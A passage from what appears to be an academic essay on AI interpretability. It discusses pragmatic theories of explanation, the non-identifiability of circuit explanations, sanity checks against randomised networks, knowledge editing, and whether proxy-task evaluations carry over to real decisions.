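This conflicts with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that a model has a unique ur-explanation, though perhaps less than it seems to. Two explanations of a network can both be true if one fills in details that the other leaves out. If two explanations imply different results for the same intervention, at least one of them is false, whatever anyone wants to use it for. Williams and colleagues can accept this, but they deny that the network itself determines how finely a researcher should divide it. They think that depends mostly on her goals.

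## Explanation as relative to a question and an audience

Williams and colleagues hold that how finely a researcher divides up a network depends on her goals. Other philosophers give goals a larger role by treating an explanation as an answer that one person gives to another, so judging it requires knowing the question and who asked it. Of the philosophical accounts, this one is closest to the task-based definitions, because both concern what people can do with an explanation.

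### Why this rather than that

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, analysed explanations as answers to why-questions. In his theory, a why-question *Q* has three parts:

*Q* = ⟨*P*, *X*, *R*⟩

*P* is the topic, the fact that someone wants explained. *X* is the contrast class, which contains the topic and the alternatives that did not happen. *R* is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason the questioner wants. People usually leave *X* and *R* to be inferred from context. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he didn't eat a pear, and then it helps to say that Eve offered him an apple. If she wants to know why he didn't refuse it, she needs to hear about his motives.

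Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a score, in thousands of pounds:

score = income − 2 × debts

The model approves anyone who scores at least 20. It refers lower-scoring applicants to a loan officer if they have been customers for at least two years, and refuses the rest. Ana earns £40,000, owes £15,000 and joined the bank a year ago. Her score is 40 − 30 = 10, and the model refuses her.

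The model refused Ana rather than approving her because her debts are too high for her income. Her short time as a customer doesn't explain this, because even after ten years the model would only have referred her to a loan officer. It refused her rather than referring her because she joined only a year ago. Her debts don't explain that, since the applicants whom the model refers have low scores too. Both explanations are correct and concern the same decision, but they answer different questions. If Ana wants to know why nobody would look at her case and the bank tells her about her debts, its answer is true but doesn't address her question.

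Ana might also ask what would have to change for the model to approve her. One answer could be that she would need to owe £5,000 less or earn £10,000 more. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, complains that researchers often call such answers "contrastive explanations", although they are hypothetical statements and not explanations of what happened.

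The relevance relation matters as well. In van Fraassen's example, one can explain why blood circulates by saying that the heart pumps it or that the body's tissues need oxygen. Ana may want to know which facts about her the model used, or she may want the bank to justify using them. An engineer might ask how training produced the rule.

The answers can depend on context without being a matter of taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* point out that one can sometimes remove this dependence by stating what the context left implicit. Once Ana has said "rather than refer me", the model's rule determines the answer. Some questions rest on a false assumption and call for a correction instead of an answer. If she asks why the model penalises her postcode, the bank should tell her that it doesn't.

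### What the context can't decide

Van Fraassen judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers. In one of his examples, a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, and rejects Janet. It seems relevant that she is a woman. But each department admits men and women at about the same rate, and women tend to apply to departments that admit fewer people. Janet applied to history, and once we know this, her sex makes no further difference:

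P(rejected | history and woman) = P(rejected | history)

Her choice of department "screens off" her sex, which makes it the better answer. The same test would help someone who suspected that a lender's model used postcodes, though van Fraassen warns against applying it mechanically. In a deterministic process, each state screens off the states before it, yet an earlier state may be an equally good answer. A network's layers form such a process, so the full activations in layer 10 screen off those in layer 0, but that does not make layer 0 a worse place to look for an explanation.

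He also used relevance to reinterpret the problem of the flagpole and its shadow. In his story, an aristocrat says that he built a tower 175 feet high because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 that year. A housemaid says instead that he killed a woman he loved and vowed that the tower's shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. If she is right, the length of the shadow seems to explain the height of the tower. A defender of a causal theory can reply that the man's *wish* for a long shadow, which came before the tower, explains the tower's height.

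Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that without limits on the relevance relation, almost anything can explain almost anything. Even the position of the stars could explain an event if the questioner counted it as relevant. If van Fraassen does set limits, they argued, he has to accept that a good theory has some objective virtue besides fitting the observations, which he would not want to do. This dilemma is less of a problem for explanations of neural networks, because researchers can record a network's activations and intervene on them. Requiring an answer to cite factors that the network uses therefore still only requires it to fit the observations.

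### Versions for machine learning

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes the correct answer to a question from a good answer for a particular audience, and recommends that AI researchers aim for the good answer. Páez goes further and says they should aim for understanding instead of explanation. A scientific explanation has to be true, and he thinks nobody can give a true causal explanation of an opaque model's decision. Even if someone could, doctors and parole officers couldn't use it without a computer scientist's training. He recommends simplified stand-ins for the model, such as small decision trees, which people can understand even though they are not strictly true of it.

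His claim of impossibility now looks too strong. The circuit that closes quotation marks is a partial causal explanation of a network's choices, and the researchers who found it measured some of its errors. But his point about audiences doesn't depend on that claim, since few parole officers could use a circuit diagram.

Nyrup and Robinson (2022) give the most explicit definition in *Explanatory pragmatism*. A model is explainable in a given conversation to the extent that an explainer can give the audience information that lets them draw the inferences they need for the purposes at issue. Their main example is a linear model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness from nine inputs, several of which describe activity in known brain areas. Neuroscientists can easily compare the model with earlier studies, so it is highly explainable for the purpose of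 further research. Deciding whether a hospital should use it, or reasoning about one patient, may require other information.

They also show why a small or simple model may not be enough. A model might predict congestion at a junction from activity in a few pixels of traffic-camera images. If those pixels show the turn-off onto a main road leading to the junction, an engineer can work out that roadworks might make the predictions unreliable. If they show a car park across the city, the rule is just as simple, but she does not know why it works or when it will stop working.

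This is nearly a task-based definition. Simulatability would measure explainability for someone whose purpose is to predict the model's outputs, but not necessarily for anyone else. Nanda's team at DeepMind, which judges methods by proxy tasks, could accept most of it. But Nyrup and Robinson don't decide which purposes count by the audience's wishes or a convenient benchmark. A bank may be content if applicants stop complaining, while a regulator thinks applicants should be able to contest a decision. This is an ethical disagreement, which a benchmark score can't resolve. A later version, *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026), describes explanation as an interaction whose quality depends on people's goals, tools and contexts as well as on faithfulness.

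Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher define explanation without reference to an audience. In *What is Interpretability?*, they argue that a phenomenon doesn't become less explainable by becoming more complicated. They discuss an 18-layer network that classifies breast tissue in mammograms. Anyone can explain one of its classifications by listing the input values and every weight and then deducing the output, but hardly anyone would understand that explanation. The authors define interpretation as the process of turning one explanation into another that its user understands better.

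The new explanation may be local, covering only some of the cases. If a network outputs the absolute value |*x*| of any number *x*, then "it outputs *x*" is an exact local explanation for positive numbers. Or it may be an approximation, in which a simpler function *g* replaces the network's function *f* and the difference between them is small on some measure, such as

∫ (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² d*x*

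A decision tree can approximate a network as closely as one likes, but for useful networks the tree tends to become so large that it is no easier to understand than the network.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find this use of "interpretation" rather stipulative, because computer scientists don't usually have an explanation they want to make clearer. They want to understand the model. That seems right, although the full list of weights does exist. Van Fraassen's theory suggests that the list is inadequate because it lets us deduce the output but doesn't pick out what led to this output rather than the one somebody expected.

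### Three kinds of understanding

If the goal is understanding, we need to know which kind. Beisbart and Räz distinguish explanatory understanding, or understanding why something is so, from objectual understanding, a grasp of a whole subject and how its parts are connected. Objectual understanding may not require any explanation. Páez adds functional understanding, a term he takes from psychology. Someone understands an alarm clock functionally if they know that it beeps because its owner set a wake-up time, even if they know nothing about the circuit that drives the buzzer. Functional understanding of a model concerns what the model is for and how its decisions vary with its inputs.

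A simulatability score measures part of functional understanding. A loan officer who has seen thousands of the bank's decisions may predict new ones very well without any idea of the formula. Páez thinks that anyone who settles for predicting a model's decisions has given up on explaining the model and trusts it like an oracle. Such a person can't tell whether the patterns the model learned from past data will hold in future, and can't find out why it made a harmful mistake.

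Explanatory understanding is harder to test, because people can repeat a correct answer without understanding it. Páez describes a man who knows why the planet is warming, because he has often heard that greenhouse gases are the cause, but who couldn't say how a huge volcanic eruption would affect the temperature. A task could therefore score people's answers to what-if questions. For a network, some of these questions should concern changes to its components as well as its inputs. Otherwise, an experienced loan officer could pass a test on a lending network by knowing how loan decisions are usually made, without understanding the network.

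Objectual understanding covers so much that any task can test only part of it. Beisbart and Räz nevertheless suggest that it may be what people mean by interpretability, since it helps with many different questions. An examiner could test someone's grasp of the bank's three-line rule fairly thoroughly. But with a large network, the examiner doesn't know the answers either, except those she can find by experiment.

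### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Scientists often want to understand something other than the model. They train a network to predict a disease, say, find out which features it relies on, and hope to learn what causes the disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine this inference. They write it as a chain:

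*f* ← *h* ← *g*

Here *f* is the phenomenon, *h* is a model that predicts it and *g* is an explanation of the model. The model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and the explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the model. On the strong reading of the chain, the explanation describes how the phenomenon actually works, while on the weak reading it describes only how the phenomenon might work, which gives scientists a hypothesis to investigate.

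Oh and Jin reject the strong reading, even for a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation. Scientists check reliability by comparing predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison tests how the phenomenon produces its outcomes, so making both more carefully would not support the strong reading. This applies to circuits as much as to simpler methods, because circuits give a more detailed account of the network but not of the phenomenon.

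For example, the pneumonia model that Lipton discussed gave asthma patients a lower risk of death, which matched the hospital's records. A faithful explanation would be that asthma lowers the model's estimate. On the strong reading, asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, which is false. On the weak reading, something about these patients may lower their risk, and doctors should find out what. In this case, it was the more aggressive treatment they received. According to Oh and Jin, even the weak reading needs outside support, because a feature may help prediction only through an accident of the training data. Scientists should take the hypothesis seriously only when existing theory, evidence from better-understood systems or a new experiment supports it.

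The argument doesn't count against explanations of the model itself. Ana can learn why the bank's model refused her whether or not people with her debts are likely to default. If the bank tells her that such people are likely to default, it is making a claim about borrowers and needs evidence about them.

### Explanations that satisfy people and are false

The main objection to tying explanation to an audience is that people can be satisfied with a false explanation. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a field divided between faithful accounts that nobody can use and appealing stories only loosely connected to what the model did. Suppose the bank tells Ana that the model refused her because she has no savings account. The model doesn't use savings, but the explanation sounds sensible, so she accepts it.

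Nyrup and Robinson consider an extreme case in which an AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the family, who believe in astrology, want only a coherent story about the illness. Nyrup and Robinson accept that an astrological story would then be a good explanation. But they add that coherence is rarely the only purpose of an explanation, and that one can plausibly argue that offering a family nothing more is paternalistic and potentially manipulative. They deliberately leave room for the opposite view, for instance that a terminally ill patient's need for a meaningful story might outweigh accuracy. Ana's case is simpler. If she wants a loan, the story about savings is a bad explanation, because she will open an account and the model will refuse her again.

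But a false explanation can also serve its purpose. Suppose the bank falsely tells Ana that it never lends to anyone who owes more than £10,000. She pays off £5,000, her score rises to 40 − 20 = 20, and the model approves her. The explanation let her draw the inference she needed, so it was good by Nyrup and Robinson's definition, unless learning the truth was also one of the purposes at issue.

Beisbart and Räz reply more firmly that people ask different questions and care about different virtues in an answer, but whether someone has properly addressed a given question is "a matter of objective fact". Ana chooses whether to ask why the model didn't approve her or why it didn't refer her, and the model's rule then determines which answers are true. On this view, the £10,000 limit is a false answer, however much it helped. Van Fraassen's theory has the same implication, because an answer of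 the form "because *A*" claims that *A* is true. Accepting this means giving up a purely task-based definition, since usefulness is no longer enough.

### Whether the reply allows for simplification

Most explanations of large models are simplified, but a simplified explanation can still be true. "The model refused you rather than referring you because you joined only a year ago" is true, even though it omits most of the bank's rule. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that such explanations must all be wrong, because a completely correct one would duplicate the model. Her argument treats incomplete explanations as incorrect.

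Other simplifications contain falsehoods. Páez compares them to a subway map, which distorts distances but has the right lines, stations and intersections. The map correctly shows a traveller where to change trains, but it may mislead one who wants to walk. Although the traveller's question determines which errors matter, whether the map contains them still depends on the railway. So the reply still holds here, provided people know what the map is for.

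The £10,000 limit is exactly right for applicants who earn £40,000, because the model approves them if they owe £10,000 or less. It is a local explanation in Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher's sense, and it became false only because the bank left out the income to which it applies. Even an honest bank might cause the same mistake by telling Ana to reduce her debts to £10,000. *GFGE* observes that the recipient may understand an explanation differently from the person who gave it. If Ana passes the advice on to her brother, who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, he will apply expecting approval and score only 10.

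The reply is harder to apply when nobody knows the model's rule. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a large network and explains it with a small decision tree that agrees with the network on 95% of applications. The bank can truthfully report that figure, and Ana can use it to judge how reliably the tree matches the network's decisions. But the tree might use postcodes where the network uses income, in which case it would be a false explanation of her refusal. Beisbart and Räz suggest requiring explanations to be true while allowing people to gain some understanding from models that are not. The bank could then say that the tree helps it understand the network, but it would have to check that the network uses the same facts about Ana before offering her the tree as the reason for her refusal.

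## Does success on the task show that the explanation is correct?

A decision tree might agree with the bank's network on every application and still give Ana a false reason for rejecting hers, because two procedures can work differently and produce the same output for every input.

Exclusive-or is a simple example. It takes two inputs, A and B, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. We can compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The two formulas need different intermediate results:

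| A | B | A or B | Both | A without B | B without A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two different formulas can give the same outputs. If a network uses one and a researcher believes it uses the other, her explanation has behavioural faithfulness but not explanatory faithfulness. She can't detect the mistake from the outputs, so she has to look inside the network.

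### Activations that fit two explanations

Looking inside may not be enough either. Suppose a network has two neurons and computes

*h*₁ = A + B

*h*₂ = max(0, 3 − 2A − 2B)

output = 6 − 3*h*₁ − 2*h*₂

| Inputs equal to 1 | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who wants to describe the neurons as logic gates has to decide when a neuron counts as "on". If any value of 1 or more counts, then *h*₁ means "at least one input is 1" and *h*₂ means "not both inputs are 1", and the network outputs 1 when both neurons are on. But she could count *h*₁ as on only at 2 and *h*₂ only at 3. Then *h*₁ means "both inputs are 1" and *h*₂ means "neither input is 1", and the network outputs 1 when both neurons are off. Both descriptions fit all the activations and outputs, but they give each neuron a different meaning.

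She can separate them with an intervention. She runs the network with one input equal to 1, so that both neurons have the value 1, and then changes *h*₁ to 2, its value when both inputs are 1. If *h*₁ means "at least one", it was already on, so the output should stay at 1. If it means "both", the change switches it on, so the output should drop. The output becomes 6 − 6 − 2 = −2, so "both" is the better description. Copying a value from one run into another is called an interchange intervention. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the explanation implies.

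Several explanations can pass this test too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that made no errors. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. In a separate search, they started from two formulas for exclusive-or and looked for neurons that could correspond to each formula's intermediate results. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including at least one for each formula.

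The larger number makes the problem look worse than it is, because two circuits that differ by one superfluous connection count separately. The search also allowed only logic gates as descriptions, but in the two-neuron example it would be more accurate to say that *h*₁ counts how many inputs are 1. The 159 placements are stronger evidence of the problem, because they passed a causal test and include two different formulas.

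The problem grew with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with formulas. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

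### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the usual analysis made a large number of comparisons without correcting for it, it found places in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing AI interpretability methods in a similar way, by applying them to a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and seeing whether they produce an explanation anyway.

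The paper's example is BERT, a language model from Google, with its weights set at random. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for correlations between its activations and whether the review was positive. Some passed the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, but that means little, since about one comparison in twenty passes by luck, and a standard correction would remove most or all of them. A probe trained on the same activations predicted sentiment better than chance, and this was probably not luck. A random network still gives each word its own list of numbers, so the average over a sentence retains some information about which words it contains. The probe can learn that "terrible" tends to appear in bad reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

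Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with autoencoders trained on copies of Pythia with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, descriptions of features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained ones. When the researchers instead gave each token fresh random numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

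That control suggests that a feature in an ordinary random model can respond reliably to a word because the word has the same numbers wherever it occurs. One feature in an untrained model, for example, responded to the word "trainers". A description that mentions the word is true of the feature, but it doesn't describe anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they kept responding to one or a few. The researchers argue that a high average score isn't evidence of a learned feature, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

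In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder but left the language model unchanged. The partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their features, against 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted changes to the model's answers. The randomisation was sometimes mild, though. One version let each feature's direction move away from its random starting point until the cosine similarity between the two fell to 0.8. Such a direction can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to the starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

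Korznikov and colleagues got a clearer result from artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They built activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and made some features much more common than others. Autoencoders of four designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

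Interchange interventions are a more demanding test than any of these scores, but their results depend on what counts as a part of the network. In the two-neuron example, each part was a neuron. Researchers more often assume that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations, and they look for that direction with a linear map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without a restriction such as linearity, and under fairly mild assumptions, there is always a map that makes any network match any algorithm perfectly. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. The activations then contain enough information to recover the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's intermediate results itself, and the researcher would wrongly credit the network with computing them.

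They also demonstrated this in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Language models with random weights can't do this, but the researchers still reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on them by using flexible maps. This is a serious problem for causal abstraction, the framework that Williams and colleagues recommend. Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem but may miss whatever a network encodes nonlinearly. More encouragingly, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on. The complexity of the map may therefore be informative even when the accuracy is not, although nobody has a principled way to trade one off against the other.

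### Testing against randomised networks

These results suggest comparing a trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets this out as a statistical test. A researcher chooses a score, such as the accuracy of a probe, and calculates it for the trained network. She then randomises the network's weights *B* times and repeats the whole analysis each time, including training a new probe. The *p*-value is

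*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

Suppose the probe is 80% accurate on the trained network, and 3 out of 100 random networks do as well or better. Then *p* = 4/101, or about 0.04. If none of them does as well, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to get below 0.05 if none does as well, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

With 100 random networks, the test changed the results of three probing experiments. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on random networks. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. In the third experiment, a probe on a small Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the model's word vectors (the numbers it assigns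 to each token before the first layer) and randomised only the later layers. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to 38% after the random layers, but the trained layers did clearly better by the end of the network. So the later layers add some information about places, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, because failing only means that a random network would have contained about as much. The result depends on what the researcher randomises. She can randomise all the weights to learn whether training made any difference, or keep the word vectors and randomise the rest to learn whether the later layers add anything to them. Comparing the network with a partly trained version would show whether the effect appeared late in training.

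An explanation can pass the test without being correct. Both logic-gate descriptions of the two-neuron network would probably beat random networks easily, because few random networks compute exclusive-or.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Editing a model's knowledge is a practical task that seems to require a correct explanation. A method called ROME replaces a fact by changing the weights in one layer of a language model. Its developers chose the layer by causal tracing, which is supposed to show where the model stores the fact. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. In tracing, researchers copy some of the original activations back into the noisy run and measure how much of the probability returns:

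tracing effect = (*P*restored − *P*noisy) / (*P*original − *P*noisy)

If restoring the activations around one layer brought the probability back to 0.46, the effect there would be about one half.

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best where the tracing effect is largest. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

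Edits succeeded at almost every layer tested, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The high scores at other layers also mean that ROME's success at layer 6 was not good evidence that the model stored its facts there. Researchers had often checked claims about location by editing that place and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed, but they rarely checked whether editing somewhere else would have worked too.

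Hase and colleagues also tried an editing task that more closely resembled tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite the noise. Tracing results predicted success on this task to some extent, but the choice of layer still mattered far more. How much an explanation helps with a task can therefore depend on how closely the task resembles the experiment that produced the explanation.

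Later work on redundancy makes the result less surprising. Also in 2023, another group found that removing components that seemed important could leave a model's behaviour unchanged because other components compensated, which they called the hydra effect. If a fact can reach the output by several routes, tracing correctly measures the effect of restoring one component but doesn't show that the fact is stored only there. Other researchers found that an intervention can activate pathways that are normally dormant, so a successful experiment may not reflect how the model usually works. Méloux and colleagues recount that defenders of that method replied, among other things, that its explanations were still useful for predicting and controlling the model, which is a good reply if explanations only need to be useful.

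### Four ways for an explanation to fail

People often call all these problems "fragility", but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure, which need different remedies.

Estimation error is the familiar statistical kind. A researcher has too little data, makes too many comparisons, or gets a result that changes with the random seed. The correlations in the random BERT are an example, and ordinary statistical practice can deal with them.

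Misspecification means that none of the explanations under consideration fits well. If a network represented the days of the week as points on a circle, a researcher who only looked for straight lines would get a poor fit, however much data she collected. She can detect this by measuring how much error remains in her best explanation.

The paper treats non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as the most fundamental of the four. The 159 placements in the exclusive-or network are an example. More data of the same kind or a more careful estimate of the score won't help choose among them, because every placement already has a perfect score.

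Finally, the researcher may have measured the wrong thing. Statisticians call the exact quantity that would answer a question the estimand. If the question is whether a network uses sentiment to choose its next word, the estimand is the effect of changing the network's representation of sentiment. A probe's accuracy instead measures whether the activations contain information about sentiment. Researchers can catch many of these mistakes by comparing their results with those from random networks, which shows how much of the score the network would have had without learning anything.

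Non-identifiability has two sources. With probes and sparse autoencoders, it arises mainly because researchers allow more explanations than the evidence can distinguish. They can reduce the number, for instance by allowing only simple probes. With ablations and circuits, it arises more often because the network itself has several mechanisms, each of which could produce the behaviour alone. Allowing fewer explanations doesn't help much in that case, and researchers need more informative experiments.

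### Whether there is one correct explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that there is a single correct explanation, and they rely on the "no miracles" argument. But that argument supports the approximate truth of successful explanations more than their uniqueness. If two incompatible explanations pass the same tests, the argument gives us equal reason to believe both, even though at least one is wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also suggest that the significance levels researchers use in practice may be much too weak to establish that an explanation is faithful.

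Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that the tests in the exclusive-or experiment were also too weak. A logic-gate description predicts only whether a neuron is on or off, while their definition requires a close match to the activations themselves. Requiring this match would rule out "at least one" and "both" as descriptions of *h*₁ in the two-neuron example, leaving "the number of inputs that are 1". This is a good reply for a network with two neurons, but in a large network the description that matches the activations best is the full record of the calculation, which they agree is usually a poor explanation. They also accept that the best level of detail depends on the interpreter's goal. Uniqueness is therefore easier to defend for descriptions that are too detailed to be much use than for the short ones that researchers are looking for.

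*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatist position that when several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them as an equivalence class instead of picking one arbitrarily, and then look for interventions that would rule some of them out. In the paper's example, a network copies its input X to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. The network still gives the right answer if we fix either neuron at 0 and leave the other alone. So a circuit containing only A, one containing only B, and one containing both all reproduce the network's behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one containing both, but no general preference for simplicity could favour A over B, because the two are interchangeable.

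Different interventions do show which circuit is correct. If we set A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit containing only B wrongly predicts 0 because it leaves out A. Doing the same to B rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves the circuit with both. We knew what to change here because we built the network. In a large model, a backup route may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

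Pragmatists of this sort can accept that a network implements one true algorithm, but they point out that anyone who wants to discover it needs evidence that singles it out. They also think researchers still need statistical checks when an explanation is useful on a task, since a benchmark without a comparison to random networks can produce false positives like the dead salmon's.

The two sides would recommend many of the same experiments but expect different results. One could repeat the exhaustive search of small networks and apply every possible interchange intervention to every neuron. If the surviving explanations were the same account in different words or at different levels of detail, that would favour Ayonrinde and Jaburi, especially if the result held in larger networks. It would also help their case if separate teams using different methods arrived at the same account of a large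 model. If incompatible explanations survived every intervention, that would favour the pragmatists. Méloux and colleagues compare this possibility to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

So far the evidence is mixed. The number of explanations grows with the size of the network but falls when the network has more tasks to do. Sutter and colleagues also found that training makes simpler maps sufficient. Large language models have far more neurons than these small networks and perform far more tasks, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

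## Does success on a stand-in task carry over to the real purpose?

A task-based definition allows more than one correct explanation, but success on the task must indicate that an explanation serves its real purpose. Few people need to predict a model's outputs for its own sake, because anyone with access to the model can run it. People want to catch its mistakes or know when to overrule it. Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed proxy tasks on the understanding that researchers would check them against real ones. Whether success on a proxy carries over is disputed, and several of the checks so far have had discouraging results.

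### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some participants had a formula with two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others had one with eight. Some could see the formula's coefficients, while for others it was a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions.

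In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people given a model guessed what it would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who could see the two-feature formula guessed its predictions best. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did, even though on ordinary apartments everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model.

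The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so the three bathrooms alone added $1,050,000 and the prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with all prices divided by ten, had the same result.

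Simulatability would have been a poor guide to how well people corrected the mistake. Of the four versions, the visible two-feature formula was the easiest to predict and the visible eight-feature formula was the hardest, but people who could see the formula were, as a group, worse at correcting the mistake than people who could not.

The later experiments suggest this happened because the formula distracted people from the apartment. When people estimated the prices before seeing any model, those with visible formulas corrected mistakes better than in the first two experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the difference between visible and hidden formulas almost disappeared. A test of how well people can predict the formula's output wouldn't detect this distraction. But the participants were not estate agents, and the finding comes mainly from one very unusual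 apartment.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues treat interpretability as a hidden property that design choices influence and that affects several measurable outcomes. This resembles Cronbach and Meehl's view of psychological tests more than a definition by any single task. But the results Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report make it less clear that interpretability is a single property, because a change that improved one outcome made another worse.

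### The same explanations in two tasks

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task directly with the decision it stood for. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, each with the question of whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered this question and was wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanations either showed four plates it classed as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

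In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendation and its explanations.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
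| Share who preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| **Deciding about the meal** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this type | 37% | 63% |

People preferred and trusted the similar plates more when predicting the AI, and the ingredient lists more when making decisions. Accuracy in the proxy task did not show that the similar plates would help people resist the AI's mistakes. Preferences in the proxy task did favour the more helpful similar plates, but this may be luck, since people making the actual decisions preferred the less helpful ingredient lists. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

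Explanations helped overall. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone, and 74% with both recommendations and explanations. But even with explanations, people were only about as accurate as the AI alone.

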